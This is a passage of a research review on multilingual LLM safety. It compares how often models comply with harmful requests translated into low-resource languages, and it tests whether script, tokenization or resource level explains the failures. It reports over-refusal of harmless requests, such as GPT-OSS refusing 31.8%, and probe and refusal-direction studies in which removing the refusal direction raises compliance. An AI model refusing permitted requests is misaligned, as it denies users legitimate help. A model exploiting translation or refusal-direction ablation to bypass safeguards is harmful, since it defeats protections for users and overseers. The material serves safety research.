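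A model could work out from context, in its later layers, what a user wants in a heavily split prompt. It might still fail to refuse a harmful request if its activations differ too much from those for the English examples in its refusal training. Whether models recognise harm in such text is a separate question, which researchers have tested with probes.

A model that complies with a harmful request may also get the answer wrong. In Lundin and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V3 answered 98% of the microeconomics questions correctly in English but only 44.6% on average in the African languages. A model with such a gap would probably also make mistakes in dangerous instructions, so a high compliance rate in a language it understands poorly can overstate the harm. These mistakes limit the harm less as models improve. R1 scored 63.2% on the same questions with the same tokenizer, and a model that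 understands a language better can give more effective help with harmful requests in it unless its refusals improve as well.

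## Do safety failures follow the script or the language?

Safety failures mostly follow the language. Two languages that share a script can have very different compliance rates, and most models do about as badly, on average, in the Latin alphabet as in other scripts. Amharic is harder to place because models often give irrelevant answers to Amharic prompts. It can look like the safest or the least safe language in a test, depending on how researchers count those answers.

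### The first findings

In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful English requests into languages with little training text. GPT-4's safeguards failed on nearly 80% of the requests, according to *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026). That figure counts a request as answered if it got through in any of several languages. Zulu and Scottish Gaelic, which had the highest individual failure rates, both use the Latin alphabet.

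In the same year, Yue Deng and colleagues studied 30 languages and also found more unsafe answers in those with less text, according to Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* Both early studies grouped languages by resource level, so they did not isolate the effect of script. But the Zulu and Scottish Gaelic results already showed that a model can fail badly in a language that doesn't use a rare script.

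### Sixty languages in 2026

The broadest current test is MSafeTemp, a dataset that Neuwinger and colleagues released in October 2026 and used to compare English and translated requests. They turned the English requests into templates, translated these into 59 languages, and produced about 2,900 variants per language. A separate model judged whether each answer was unsafe. Average compliance after translation ranged from 0.4% for both Qwen3.5 27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B to 13.7% for Olmo 3.1 32B, with Gemma 4 31B at 4.2%. The table shows compliance rates (%) for a selection of languages.

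| Script | Language | Olmo 3.1 | Llama 3.3 | Gemma 4 | GPT-OSS | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | French | 2.4 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Latin | Albanian | 25.8 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Latin | Basque | 18.2 | 5.7 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Latin | Yoruba | 16.8 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Latin | Zulu | 15.2 | 7.6 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Cyrillic | Russian | 5.7 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
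| Cyrillic | Belarusian | 19.2 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Devanagari | Hindi | 18.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Arabic | Urdu | 24.0 | 9.6 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bengali | Bengali | 25.1 | 14.0 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Armenian | Armenian | 9.3 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Ethiopic | Amharic | 7.8 | 9.6 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 0.6 |

Olmo 3.1 complied about as often in Albanian as in Bengali, and in Armenian and Amharic it complied less often than its average. It was safer in Armenian than in Albanian. Yet if it still uses GPT-4's vocabulary, as OLMo 2 did, an Armenian request takes about ten times as many tokens as its English version. GPT-OSS, which uses a version of GPT-4o's tokenizer, complied at nearly the same rate in Amharic and Basque, although that tokenizer splits Amharic far more heavily.

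Averages over all the languages show the same pattern. The next table compares the mean compliance rate (%) in the 39 Latin-script languages with the mean in 19 languages in other scripts. It leaves out English because it is the source language, and Serbian because it uses both Latin and Cyrillic. Apertus is a family of open models from Switzerland.

| Model | Latin alphabet | Other scripts |
|---|---|---|
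| Olmo 3.1 32B | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus 70B | 13 | 13 |
| Apertus 8B | 10 | 10 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4 | 8 |

Llama is the exception, with a compliance rate twice as high for non-Latin scripts as for Latin script. Heavy splitting could be part of the reason, since its tokenizer needs almost six times as many tokens for Bengali as for English. But its four highest rates were in Yoruba (16.0%), Nepali (15.7%), Japanese (14.5%) and Bengali (14.0%), and neither Yoruba nor Japanese uses a rare script. Nepali and Hindi are both written in Devanagari, yet the rate for Nepali is almost three times that for Hindi. Hindi and Thai (4.5%) are among the eight languages Meta supports in Llama 3.3, so deliberate training in a language may matter more than its script.

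A newer model, Apertus v1.5 8B, shows the clearest effect of language. It complied with only 1.9% of requests on average, but with 15.5% in Yoruba, 11.1% in Hausa, 9.0% in Zulu and 8.4% in Swahili. Its seven highest rates were all in languages that use the Latin alphabet. The rates in Amharic, Bengali and Armenian were between 3% and 4%.

The tokenizer explanation predicts more compliance in Amharic than in Yoruba if the two languages have equally little text, but six of the eight models in MSafeTemp complied more often in Yoruba. It also predicts unusually high compliance in Hindi. The Hindi rate is well above average for Olmo, but close to or below average for the other seven models.

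Hindi and Urdu make another useful pair because their everyday spoken forms are very similar. Hindi letters take three bytes each and Urdu letters take two, which puts Hindi at a disadvantage in tokenization. But seven of the eight models complied more often in Urdu, though the differences were often small. Urdu has less training text than Hindi, which may explain the result.

### Refusing harmless requests

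A model can achieve a low compliance rate by refusing harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so Neuwinger and colleagues filled the same templates with harmless phrases and counted how often each model refused. GPT-OSS refused 31.8% of these requests on average and Qwen3.5 refused 3.5%, so only Qwen3.5 combined a low compliance rate with few unnecessary refusals. Gemma 4 refused 3.2%, Olmo 4.6% and Llama 7.7%.

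Olmo refused 11.7% of the harmless requests in English and 13.1% in Chinese, but only 0.8% in Amharic and Zulu, and none in Armenian. It seems to refuse fewer requests of every kind in languages it handles less well, whatever their script. GPT-OSS refused least in Amharic, at 17.4%. Llama does not fit this pattern, since it refused 0.7% in English and 27.8% in Dutch.

Some of these refusals may have been justified. Safety experts who checked a sample of the requests agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. They often disagreed with a harmless label because the softened request still seemed harmful to them.

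Refusals can disappear when the language changes but the alphabet stays the same. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to complete 4,900 sentences about social groups, none of which asked for anything harmful. It refused 169 of them in English and none in Swahili, which uses the same alphabet. Most of the refusals involved race or ethnicity, and the researchers suspect that particular English words triggered them.

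### Languages that share a script

Older models show much larger differences within a script. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, used Google Translate to translate 572 harmful English requests into 13 other languages. They translated the answers back into English, and WildGuard, an English-language classifier, judged whether the model had refused. The table shows the compliance rates (%) in seven of the languages.

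| Language | Script | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Polish | Latin | 9.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Yoruba | Latin | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Arabic | Arabic | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Thai | Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Korean | Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |

Yoruba, which uses the Latin alphabet, had by far the highest compliance rate in every model. Thai has its own script, and Llama 3.1 complied only about an eighth as often in Thai as in Yoruba.

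Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added three languages written in Cyrillic and tested Qwen2.5 14B. The model complied with 24.7% of requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik, compared with 61.5% in Yoruba and 4.9% in English. Tokenizers do not split all Cyrillic languages equally, but a difference in splitting is unlikely to explain a range this wide. Resource level fits the order of the languages much better. On a published scale from 0 (least text and data) to 5, English scores 5, Belarusian 3, Yoruba 2, and Bashkir and Tajik 1. (Both studies also examined the models' activations, which the next section covers.)

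Script might still matter for reasons unrelated to splitting. Belarusian is closely related to Russian and shares its alphabet, so a model can reuse much of what it has learned from Russian text. Tajik and Persian speakers can understand each other, but Persian uses the Arabic script, so a model may benefit less from its Persian training when it reads Tajik. Ivanova did not test this explanation, and the shortage of Tajik training data could account for the result on its own.

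Atil and colleagues compared ten languages, three of which they class as low-resource. Of those three, Swahili uses the Latin alphabet, while Bengali and Telugu each have their own script. The table shows the percentage of 200 direct harmful requests that received an unsafe answer.

| Model | English | Turkish | Swahili | Bengali | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
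| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 46.5 | 45.0 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 | 28.0 | 33.0 | 38.0 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5 | 26.5 | 17.0 | 44.5 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0 | 12.5 | 39.5 | 15.5 | 35.5 |

These results give less support to the view that script hardly matters. Both Llama models and the smaller Qwen model gave more unsafe answers in Bengali and Telugu than in Swahili, but the larger Qwen model did worst in Swahili. The ranking of languages also depends on which requests are used. On a second set of 520 requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 34.8% in Swahili and 34.0% in Telugu, although its tokenizer uses more than eight times as many tokens for Telugu as for English.

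### Answers that neither refuse nor help

Studies differ in how they count irrelevant answers. Wang et al. and Ivanova divide answers into refusals and compliance, so an irrelevant answer can count as compliance. In Belarusian, Ivanova reports a compliance rate of 24.7%, but a rate of 16% on a stricter measure of successful attacks. Neuwinger et al. and Atil et al. count only unsafe answers, so an incoherent model looks safer in their tests. This may partly explain why Yoruba rates are so much higher in the first two studies.

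*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by sorting answers into three groups. An answer is refused if the model openly declines, jailbroken if it gives substantial harmful help, and deflected if it does neither. Across 16 models, the average refusal rate for harmful requests was 78.1% in English and 62.7% in six African languages. Jailbroken answers rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%, while deflected answers rose from 6.1% to 20.1%, so most of the drop in refusals was replaced by irrelevant or confused answers.

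An automatic judge assigned those labels. For a smaller sample, three native speakers per language labelled answers from five models to the same 50 requests. The table gives the majority verdicts as percentages, and its last column is the sum of the harmful and deflected answers.

| Language | Script | Refused | Harmful | Deflected | Not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Latin | 61.6 | 29.2 | 9.2 | 38.4 |
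| Hausa | Latin | 42.8 | 47.6 | 9.6 | 57.2 |
| Chichewa | Latin | 36.4 | 41.6 | 22.0 | 63.6 |
| Yoruba | Latin | 26.8 | 34.4 | 38.8 | 73.2 |
| Igbo | Latin | 26.8 | 22.0 | 51.2 | 73.2 |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 15.2 | 21.6 | 63.2 | 84.8 |

Amharic has the fewest harmful answers of the six languages and also the fewest refusals. It therefore ranks as the safest if only harmful answers count as failures, but as the least safe if everything except a refusal does. Olmo's low Amharic and Armenian rates in MSafeTemp may also come from misunderstanding requests rather than refusing them, since it refused almost no harmless requests in either language.

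Akinode and colleagues suggest that models deflect Amharic requests mainly because tokenizers split the Ethiopic (Ge'ez) script so heavily. They point out that Hausa has a similar resource level but far fewer deflected answers. The hypothesis is reasonable, but Amharic is the only language in their study with a non-Latin script, and models also deflected half of the requests in Igbo, which uses Latin script.

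Their results for different sets of requests make the hypothesis less likely. One set was translated directly from an English benchmark. Across the nine models with detailed results, the automatic judge labelled about 7% of the answers in Amharic as deflected, compared with 9% in Hausa and 16% in Yoruba. For another set, Nigerian writers composed requests in English, and translators then adapted them to local settings. On this set, the share rose to 37% in Amharic, 17% in Hausa and 24% in Yoruba. The tokenizer splits Amharic heavily in both sets, so splitting alone cannot explain the increase. The models may have struggled with the local references, or the translations may have been worse, since a different translator handled most of the second set. Heavy splitting could still make unfamiliar names and institutions especially hard to recognise.

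The same problem appears with harmless requests. On average, eight models deflected 13% of them in English, 31% in Amharic and 38% in Yoruba.

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten African languages and found many cases of what it calls incidental non-assistance, in which a model gives no harmful help only because its answer is incoherent, incomplete or off-topic. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.0 out of 100 for handling risk in English but only 32.2 in the African languages, and its score for language quality fell from 74.1 to 8.4. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 98.8 for handling risk in English and 96.7 in the African languages. Nine of the ten languages use the Latin alphabet, so the weaker models' low averages must come largely from Latin-script languages. Only Amharic uses another script, Ethiopic, and one language is not enough to measure the effect of script.

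### Errors from translation and automatic judges

A bad translation can remove the harm from a request or make the request unintelligible. Native speakers who checked the Swahili sentences in the study by Zhang and colleagues found errors in grammar, tense and vocabulary, including an invented word for "Sikh". Ivanova reviewed the Bashkir and Tajik requests by hand, but relied on fluency in Russian and a background in Turkish and Persian. Some of the very high compliance rates in those two languages could therefore reflect requests whose meaning changed in translation.

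MSafeTemp has a similar weakness in rare scripts. A language model translated its templates, and human raters checked only 11 languages, with one or two raters for each. Those 11 did not include Amharic, Armenian, Bengali or Hindi.

Automatic judges also make more mistakes in some languages. In TukaBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with native speakers on 80% of Swahili answers but only 57% of Amharic ones. Akinode and colleagues attribute the low Amharic figure partly to the script, but agreement was almost as low in Igbo, at 58%, and Igbo uses the Latin alphabet. Two newer judges, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5, agreed with the speakers on only 60% to 63% of the Amharic answers.

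Azime and colleagues report much better results for GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge. Reviewers agreed with its verdicts on how safely a model had behaved in 92% of Amharic cases, 96% of Swahili cases and 90% of Yoruba cases. However, these reviewers only had to accept or reject the judge's verdict, whereas the speakers in TukaBench chose their own labels. People may accept a plausible verdict that they would not have reached themselves, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

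Researchers also disagree about whether to translate answers before judging them. Wang and colleagues translated them, but Atil and colleagues judged them in the original language after preliminary tests suggested this was more accurate.

Models used as judges sometimes return no judgement. When Azime and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to assess answers to unsafe requests, 63% of its judgements failed or were blocked in English and 71% in the African languages. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 5% and 36%. If researchers drop the missing cases, they may lose the most dangerous requests, and more of them in some languages than in others.

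The choice of requests can matter as much as the language. In TukaBench, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 3% of the English requests from the original benchmark, but to 23% of the English requests adapted to African settings. Compliance rates from different benchmarks are therefore a poor basis for ranking languages.

### What role is left for the script?

Measurement errors are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Models also fail in Yoruba, Zulu and Albanian, which use the Latin script, and failure rates differ severalfold among languages written in Cyrillic and among those written in Devanagari. Script therefore can't be the only cause, though splitting text into many tokens could still have a smaller effect.

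A language can use the Latin alphabet and still be heavily split. On GPT-4o's tokenizer, Roy and colleagues found a higher token premium for Yoruba than for Bengali, so a high compliance rate in Yoruba is not clear evidence against the tokenizer explanation. A fair test has to compare token counts directly and account for the amount of training text.

Comparing Amharic with Yoruba raises a similar difficulty. In a large collection of web text that Azime and colleagues cite, Amharic has 509 megabytes and Yoruba 239. Amharic letters take three bytes each, so the two languages differ less in content than in megabytes. If they have similar amounts of text, the tokenizer explanation would predict the lower refusal rate in Amharic (15%, against 27% in Yoruba, in the human labels), even though the models gave fewer harmful answers in Amharic.

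These tests also leave out Khmer, Lao, Burmese, Tibetan, Odia and Santali, whose scripts are the most heavily split. Amharic is the closest substitute, but current models' tokenizers split it less than some of these languages.

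## Does a model still recognise harm in heavily split text?

Models often still recognise harm in heavily split text, at least when the harm is obvious. In experiments on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the activations still separated plainly harmful requests from plainly harmless ones in Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala, even though the models answered many of the harmful ones. When other researchers used harmless requests that looked like harmful ones, the separation was much worse in Amharic and Telugu, but it was also worse in Swahili, which uses the Latin alphabet. These experiments compared languages, so we cannot tell from them whether heavy splitting was the cause.

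A compliance rate doesn't reveal whether a model recognised the harm in a request it answered. To find out, researchers look at the activations.

### The harmfulness and refusal directions

A model's activation at a given token and layer is a list of thousands of numbers, which we can picture as a point in space. To find a harmfulness direction, researchers run harmful and harmless requests through the model, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other:

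v = average activation for harmful requests − average activation for harmless requests

The direction v points from the harmless group towards the harmful one. A request with activation h then gets a harmfulness score, which measures how far h lies along that direction:

score = (h · v) ÷ length of v

To calculate h · v, we multiply each number in h by the matching number in v and add the results. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 3) for harmful requests and (1, 0) for harmless ones. Then v is (4, 3), which has a length of 5. The average harmful request scores (5 × 4 + 3 × 3) ÷ 5 = 5.8, and the average harmless one scores 0.8.

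The same kind of subtraction can also give a refusal direction, depending on where in the prompt the activations come from. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which belongs to the template that chat software adds after the request. At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, so harmful requests that the model answered still tended to lie near those it refused. At the end of the prompt, activations grouped by whether the model refused, so the harmful requests it answered tended to lie near the harmless ones it answered. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply, if that information does not produce a strong enough refusal signal a few tokens later.

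Zhao and colleagues also tested how the two directions affect the model's responses. They added a question to each request that asked whether the request could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". When they pushed the activations of harmless requests along the harmfulness direction, the answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer unchanged. Without the added question, pushing along either direction made the model refuse.

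When the team posted *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* on LessWrong, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may only produce the words of a refusal, and that it is unclear whether models have any deeper concept of declining. *HARC* (2026) again found that the harmfulness and refusal directions are separable, and trained models to link them more closely.

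Studies of other languages use the terms "refusal direction" and "harmfulness direction" loosely. Two teams can use different names for directions computed with the same formula from largely the same requests. Most of these studies also take activations from the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that these depend more on whether the model refuses than on whether the request is harmful. The studies' results may therefore reflect refusal more than recognition of harm.

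### Three ways for recognition to fail

A model can fail to refuse a harmful request in another language because it does not represent the harm, represents it too weakly, or represents it somewhere that does not affect refusal. The table continues the example above, with a model that refuses any request scoring over 3. Harmless requests are assumed to average (1, 0) in both languages.

| How the model represents the harm | Activation | Score | Refuses? |
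|---|---|---|---|
| As in English | (5, 3) | 5.8 | Yes |
| Not at all | (1, 0) | 0.8 | No |
| Too weakly | (2, 1) | 2.2 | No |
| Elsewhere | (−2, 4) | 0.8 | No |

If the model does not represent the harm at all, the activation is the same as for a harmless request, and no probe can detect a difference. If it represents the harm weakly, the English score rises but stays below the threshold. If it represents the harm in a different direction, the activation clearly differs from a harmless one, but the English score does not measure that difference. A probe trained on the language of the request could detect it. The signal may also be in a different layer from the one researchers examine.

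Most studies report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It depends only on the order of the scores. If every harmful request in a language scored 2.2 and every harmless one 0.8, AUROC would be a perfect 1.0, but the model would refuse nothing if its refusal threshold were above 2.2.

When a dangerous word is split into many tokens, a model could in principle fail to combine them, combine them only partly, or finish combining them a few layers later than it does in English. Scarce training text could have the same effects.

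The first failure is likely when a model barely understands the language. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested whether four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could identify what a user was requesting. They succeeded for 99.2% of English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in four lower-resource languages. The share of answers that failed to carry out the request also rose, from 8.2% in English to 22.0% in those languages, while refusals stayed near 25%.

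### Similar directions, poor separation

Wang and colleagues computed refusal directions for 14 languages and found them nearly parallel. Removing the English direction from a model's activations sharply increased compliance in every language they tested, including Thai, Korean and Arabic. Refusal therefore seems to work through much the same mechanism whatever the script. The directions may have looked more alike because the researchers left out harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse, so each direction describes cases in which refusal was already working.

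Wang and colleagues argue that refusal fails more often in some languages, even with a shared mechanism, because harmful and harmless requests lie too close together outside English. They measured this separation with the silhouette score, which compares a point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. A score of 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

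| Language | Script | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 0.496 | 0.389 | 0.306 |
| German | Latin | 0.218 | 0.241 | 0.288 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 0.227 | 0.196 | 0.283 |
| Thai | Thai | 0.241 | 0.214 | 0.276 |
| Yoruba | Latin | 0.317 | 0.288 | 0.230 |

English has the best separation in all three models, but the other scores do not support the explanation well. In Llama, Yoruba requests are better separated than German ones, although the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to harmful requests forming an unusually compact group. There is also little sign that script affects separation, since Thai scores slightly higher than German in Llama and slightly lower in the other two models.

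In Qwen2.5 14B, Ivanova found a much steeper decline, especially in two of the three Cyrillic-script languages.

| Language | Silhouette score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 0.345–0.377 |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 0.155–0.195 |
| Yoruba | 0.085 | – |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 0.061–0.082 |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 0.045–0.061 |

These scores come from layer 30, where the English refusal direction works best. There, the Belarusian direction closely matched the English one, but the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to it. Bashkir matched English best at around layers 35 to 40, and Tajik at around layers 20 to 25. Some of the apparent loss may therefore be a shift to other layers, the third kind of failure. Adding the English direction at the usual layer also cut compliance by about half in Bashkir and Tajik, so the refusal mechanism still partly worked in those languages.

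The Bashkir and Tajik directions may also be unreliable, because the model rarely refused in either language, leaving little refusal behaviour to measure. Scores are also hard to compare across models. Yoruba scores 0.288 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that Wang and colleagues used, but 0.085 in the larger version that Ivanova used. Even so, the Cyrillic results show that harmful and harmless requests can be poorly separated in a language that does not use a rare script.

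### Harm that the model represents but does not act on

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, extended Wang and colleagues' dataset to 23 languages, including some with more heavily split scripts. Six of the languages are low-resource: Swahili and Yoruba, which use the Latin alphabet, and Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala, which use other scripts. They computed one harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in all the others.

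In most languages, the scores separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.85, and even the weakest results were far above chance. These languages included several where the model refused few harmful requests, so many of the failures cannot be due to a complete absence of the harm signal.

The scores did shift, however. Harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average than those in high-resource ones, as in the "too weakly" row of the example. To test whether the low scores mattered, Aziz and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to the activations in increasing amounts. Refusals rose, but requests in low-resource languages needed a larger push. (The researchers also reset the threshold for each language, which recovered many of the missing refusals.)

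The model still did not refuse some harmful requests after this treatment. Aziz and colleagues divided these requests into two groups. In the first, a classifier applied to the model's activations had wrongly labelled the request harmless. In the second, the classifier had correctly labelled the request harmful and the researchers had added the direction, but the model still did not refuse.

| Model | Classifier missed the harm | Classifier found the harm, but no refusal |
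|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.2% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.7% | 6.3% |

The paper's title is too general for these results. It fits most of Qwen's remaining failures, but nearly all of Gemma's occurred because the classifier missed the harm. Gemma also refused far more often in low-resource languages to begin with, so its remaining failures may be the hardest cases.

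Refusal rates did not separate the four rare scripts from the others. Without any intervention, Qwen refused harmful requests more often in Khmer (31.1%) than in Swahili (22.9%), although its refusal rate was lowest in Amharic (4.4%).

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that a multilingual model's harmfulness signal was weaker in several Indian languages than in English, though its direction was similar. At layer 11, the average cosine similarity of the harmfulness directions (1 for parallel, 0 for perpendicular) was 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. But the English direction had a length of 37.4, compared with 22 to 25 for the others, so harmful and harmless requests lay further apart in English. A probe was also about seven percentage points more accurate in English.

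That model detected harm in its middle layers and formed the refusal in later layers, along a different direction. In the middle layers, a probe could identify the language of the text only 40% of the time, down from 99.6% in the first layer. Most major Indian languages have their own scripts, so a different script does not by itself prevent a model from representing harm much as it does in English. However, tokenizers vary greatly in how heavily they split these scripts, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting.

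### Does the probe detect harm or just alarming words?

Aziz and colleagues' harmless requests were ordinary instructions unrelated to the harmful ones. A probe can therefore separate the two groups by topic, vocabulary or style rather than by harm. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that this inflates the results. In their own test with unrelated harmless prompts, a classifier given only the length of each prompt reached an AUROC of 0.688.

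Probes were trained on English activations and applied to nine other languages. In the easy test, the harmful requests came from AdvBench, a standard safety dataset, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. In the hard test, both came from XSTest, whose harmless prompts look like harmful ones. The table shows AUROC for Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, and omits French, which was almost unaffected.

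| Language | Script | Qwen, unrelated | Qwen, look-alike | Aya, unrelated | Aya, look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Spanish | Latin | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Vietnamese | Latin | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Mandarin | Chinese | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Arabic | Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
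| Telugu | Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | Latin | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

The probe appears to work in every language when the harmless requests are unrelated to the harmful ones. When the harmless requests resemble the harmful ones, the probe on Qwen does barely better than chance in Amharic (95% confidence interval 0.496 to 0.601). Scores in Telugu and Swahili fall to almost the same level as each other, even though Telugu had the most tokens per word of the nine languages and Swahili uses the Latin alphabet. This similarity is evidence against splitting as the main cause, though splitting could still partly explain the much lower Amharic score. Token counts correlated with the size of the drop, but nine languages are too few to separate their effect from that of resource level.

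### Problems with the look-alike test

The hard test depends on what is in XSTest, which Balani and Panda describe incorrectly. They call its 200 contrast prompts "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones", but also use them as the harmful examples. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) apply that description to the other 250 prompts, which are safe questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill weeds in a garden or kill time at an airport. The 200 contrasts are clearly unsafe prompts that they made by changing the safe ones as little as possible.

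The mistake is probably only in the description. Balani and Panda treat 200 prompts as harmful and 250 as harmless, which matches the real dataset, and their English probe separates the two groups almost perfectly.

Other weaknesses affect the results themselves. Balani and Panda say that their two tests differ only in how closely the harmless requests resemble the harmful ones, but the harmful requests and the layer differ too. For each test, they used the layer that worked best in English, which in Qwen was layer 13 for the easy test and layer 23 for the hard one. If a language's harm signal peaks at a different layer, as Ivanova found for Bashkir, measuring it at the best English layer could make it look weaker than it is.

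Translation is a more serious problem. Röttger and colleagues built many of their safe prompts on English figures of speech and words with two meanings. "Kill time" is harmless in English, but a literal translation may be nonsense or may sound like a request about killing, so a probe that classified the translation as harmful would not necessarily be wrong.

Balani and Panda checked the translations by translating them back into English and measuring how closely the characters matched the original. Amharic had the lowest score of the nine languages, 55.5 out of 100. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, yet AUROC fell much further in Telugu. Mandarin and Swahili also had similar scores, 62.4 and 61.9, but their AUROCs on Qwen were 0.964 and 0.786. Poor translation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern. However, a safe prompt may differ from its unsafe counterpart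 by a single word, and a check that measures similarity across a whole sentence could easily miss an error in that word.

Harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones can also make a probe much less reliable, even when the language stays the same. In an experiment by Schwarz (2026), cited by Balani and Panda, the AUROC of a simple difference-of-averages probe fell from over 0.99 to between 0.59 and 0.69 when each harmful request had a closely matched harmless one.

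The findings of Aziz and colleagues are compatible with those of Balani and Panda. Low-resource prompts do carry a signal that distinguishes obviously harmful requests, and strengthening it makes the model refuse. Testing on obvious requests cannot establish whether the signal represents harm or something that usually accompanies it, such as a violent topic. Even a rough signal would be enough to refuse these requests, so when refusal fails, the model has not used a signal that was present. Distinguishing a gardener's question from a dangerous one would require a more precise signal.

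### Probes trained in the language itself

When a probe trained on English fails in another language, harm may be missing from the activations or just represented differently. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) trained a separate probe for each of 18 languages. Its harmful and harmless examples were also better matched than those in either of the previous tests. A language model replaced the harmful phrases in 385 English prompts with harmless ones, and human reviewers checked that the structure and length stayed the same. The researchers then translated both versions with Google Translate.

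They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, and grouped the languages into four resource tiers. In the top three tiers, which include Hindi and Swahili, probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards. An English-trained probe did worse than that in Swahili in Balani and Panda's test, which suggests that some of the information it missed was present in a different form. The comparison is rough, because the prompts were different and a probe trained on Swahili can learn which Swahili words mark the harmful version.

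In the lowest tier, the probes for Yoruba and Zulu fell to near chance in the late layers. This is the clearest evidence that a model can fail to represent harm, but both languages use the Latin alphabet, as do the translations for the rest of the tier (Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese). The study did not include low-resource languages in rare scripts, such as Amharic and Khmer.

The Yoruba result also supports Balani and Panda's point about harmless examples. Aziz and colleagues could distinguish harmful Yoruba requests from unrelated harmless ones well above chance in two of the same models, whereas Ifebi and colleagues found little or no signal in the late layers when they used matched pairs. Translation may have contributed to the weaker result, since a small difference between two English sentences can disappear in Yoruba.

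Ifebi and colleagues conclude that models usually fail because the harm signal is weak. The model represents the harm, but the representation barely overlaps with the refusal direction. They measured the angle between the parts of the activation space that hold harm information in English and in each of the other languages, where 0° is complete overlap and 90° is none. The angle was 40° to 65° for the highest-resource languages and about 85° to 90° for the lowest-resource tier.

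These angles seem hard to reconcile with the nearly parallel directions Wang and colleagues found, though part of the difference may come from the method. With a few hundred examples and thousands of dimensions, many different probes can separate the same two groups equally well, so two probes may point in different directions even when the underlying representations are similar. Directions computed from averages are less sensitive to this.

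### Amharic compared with its neighbours

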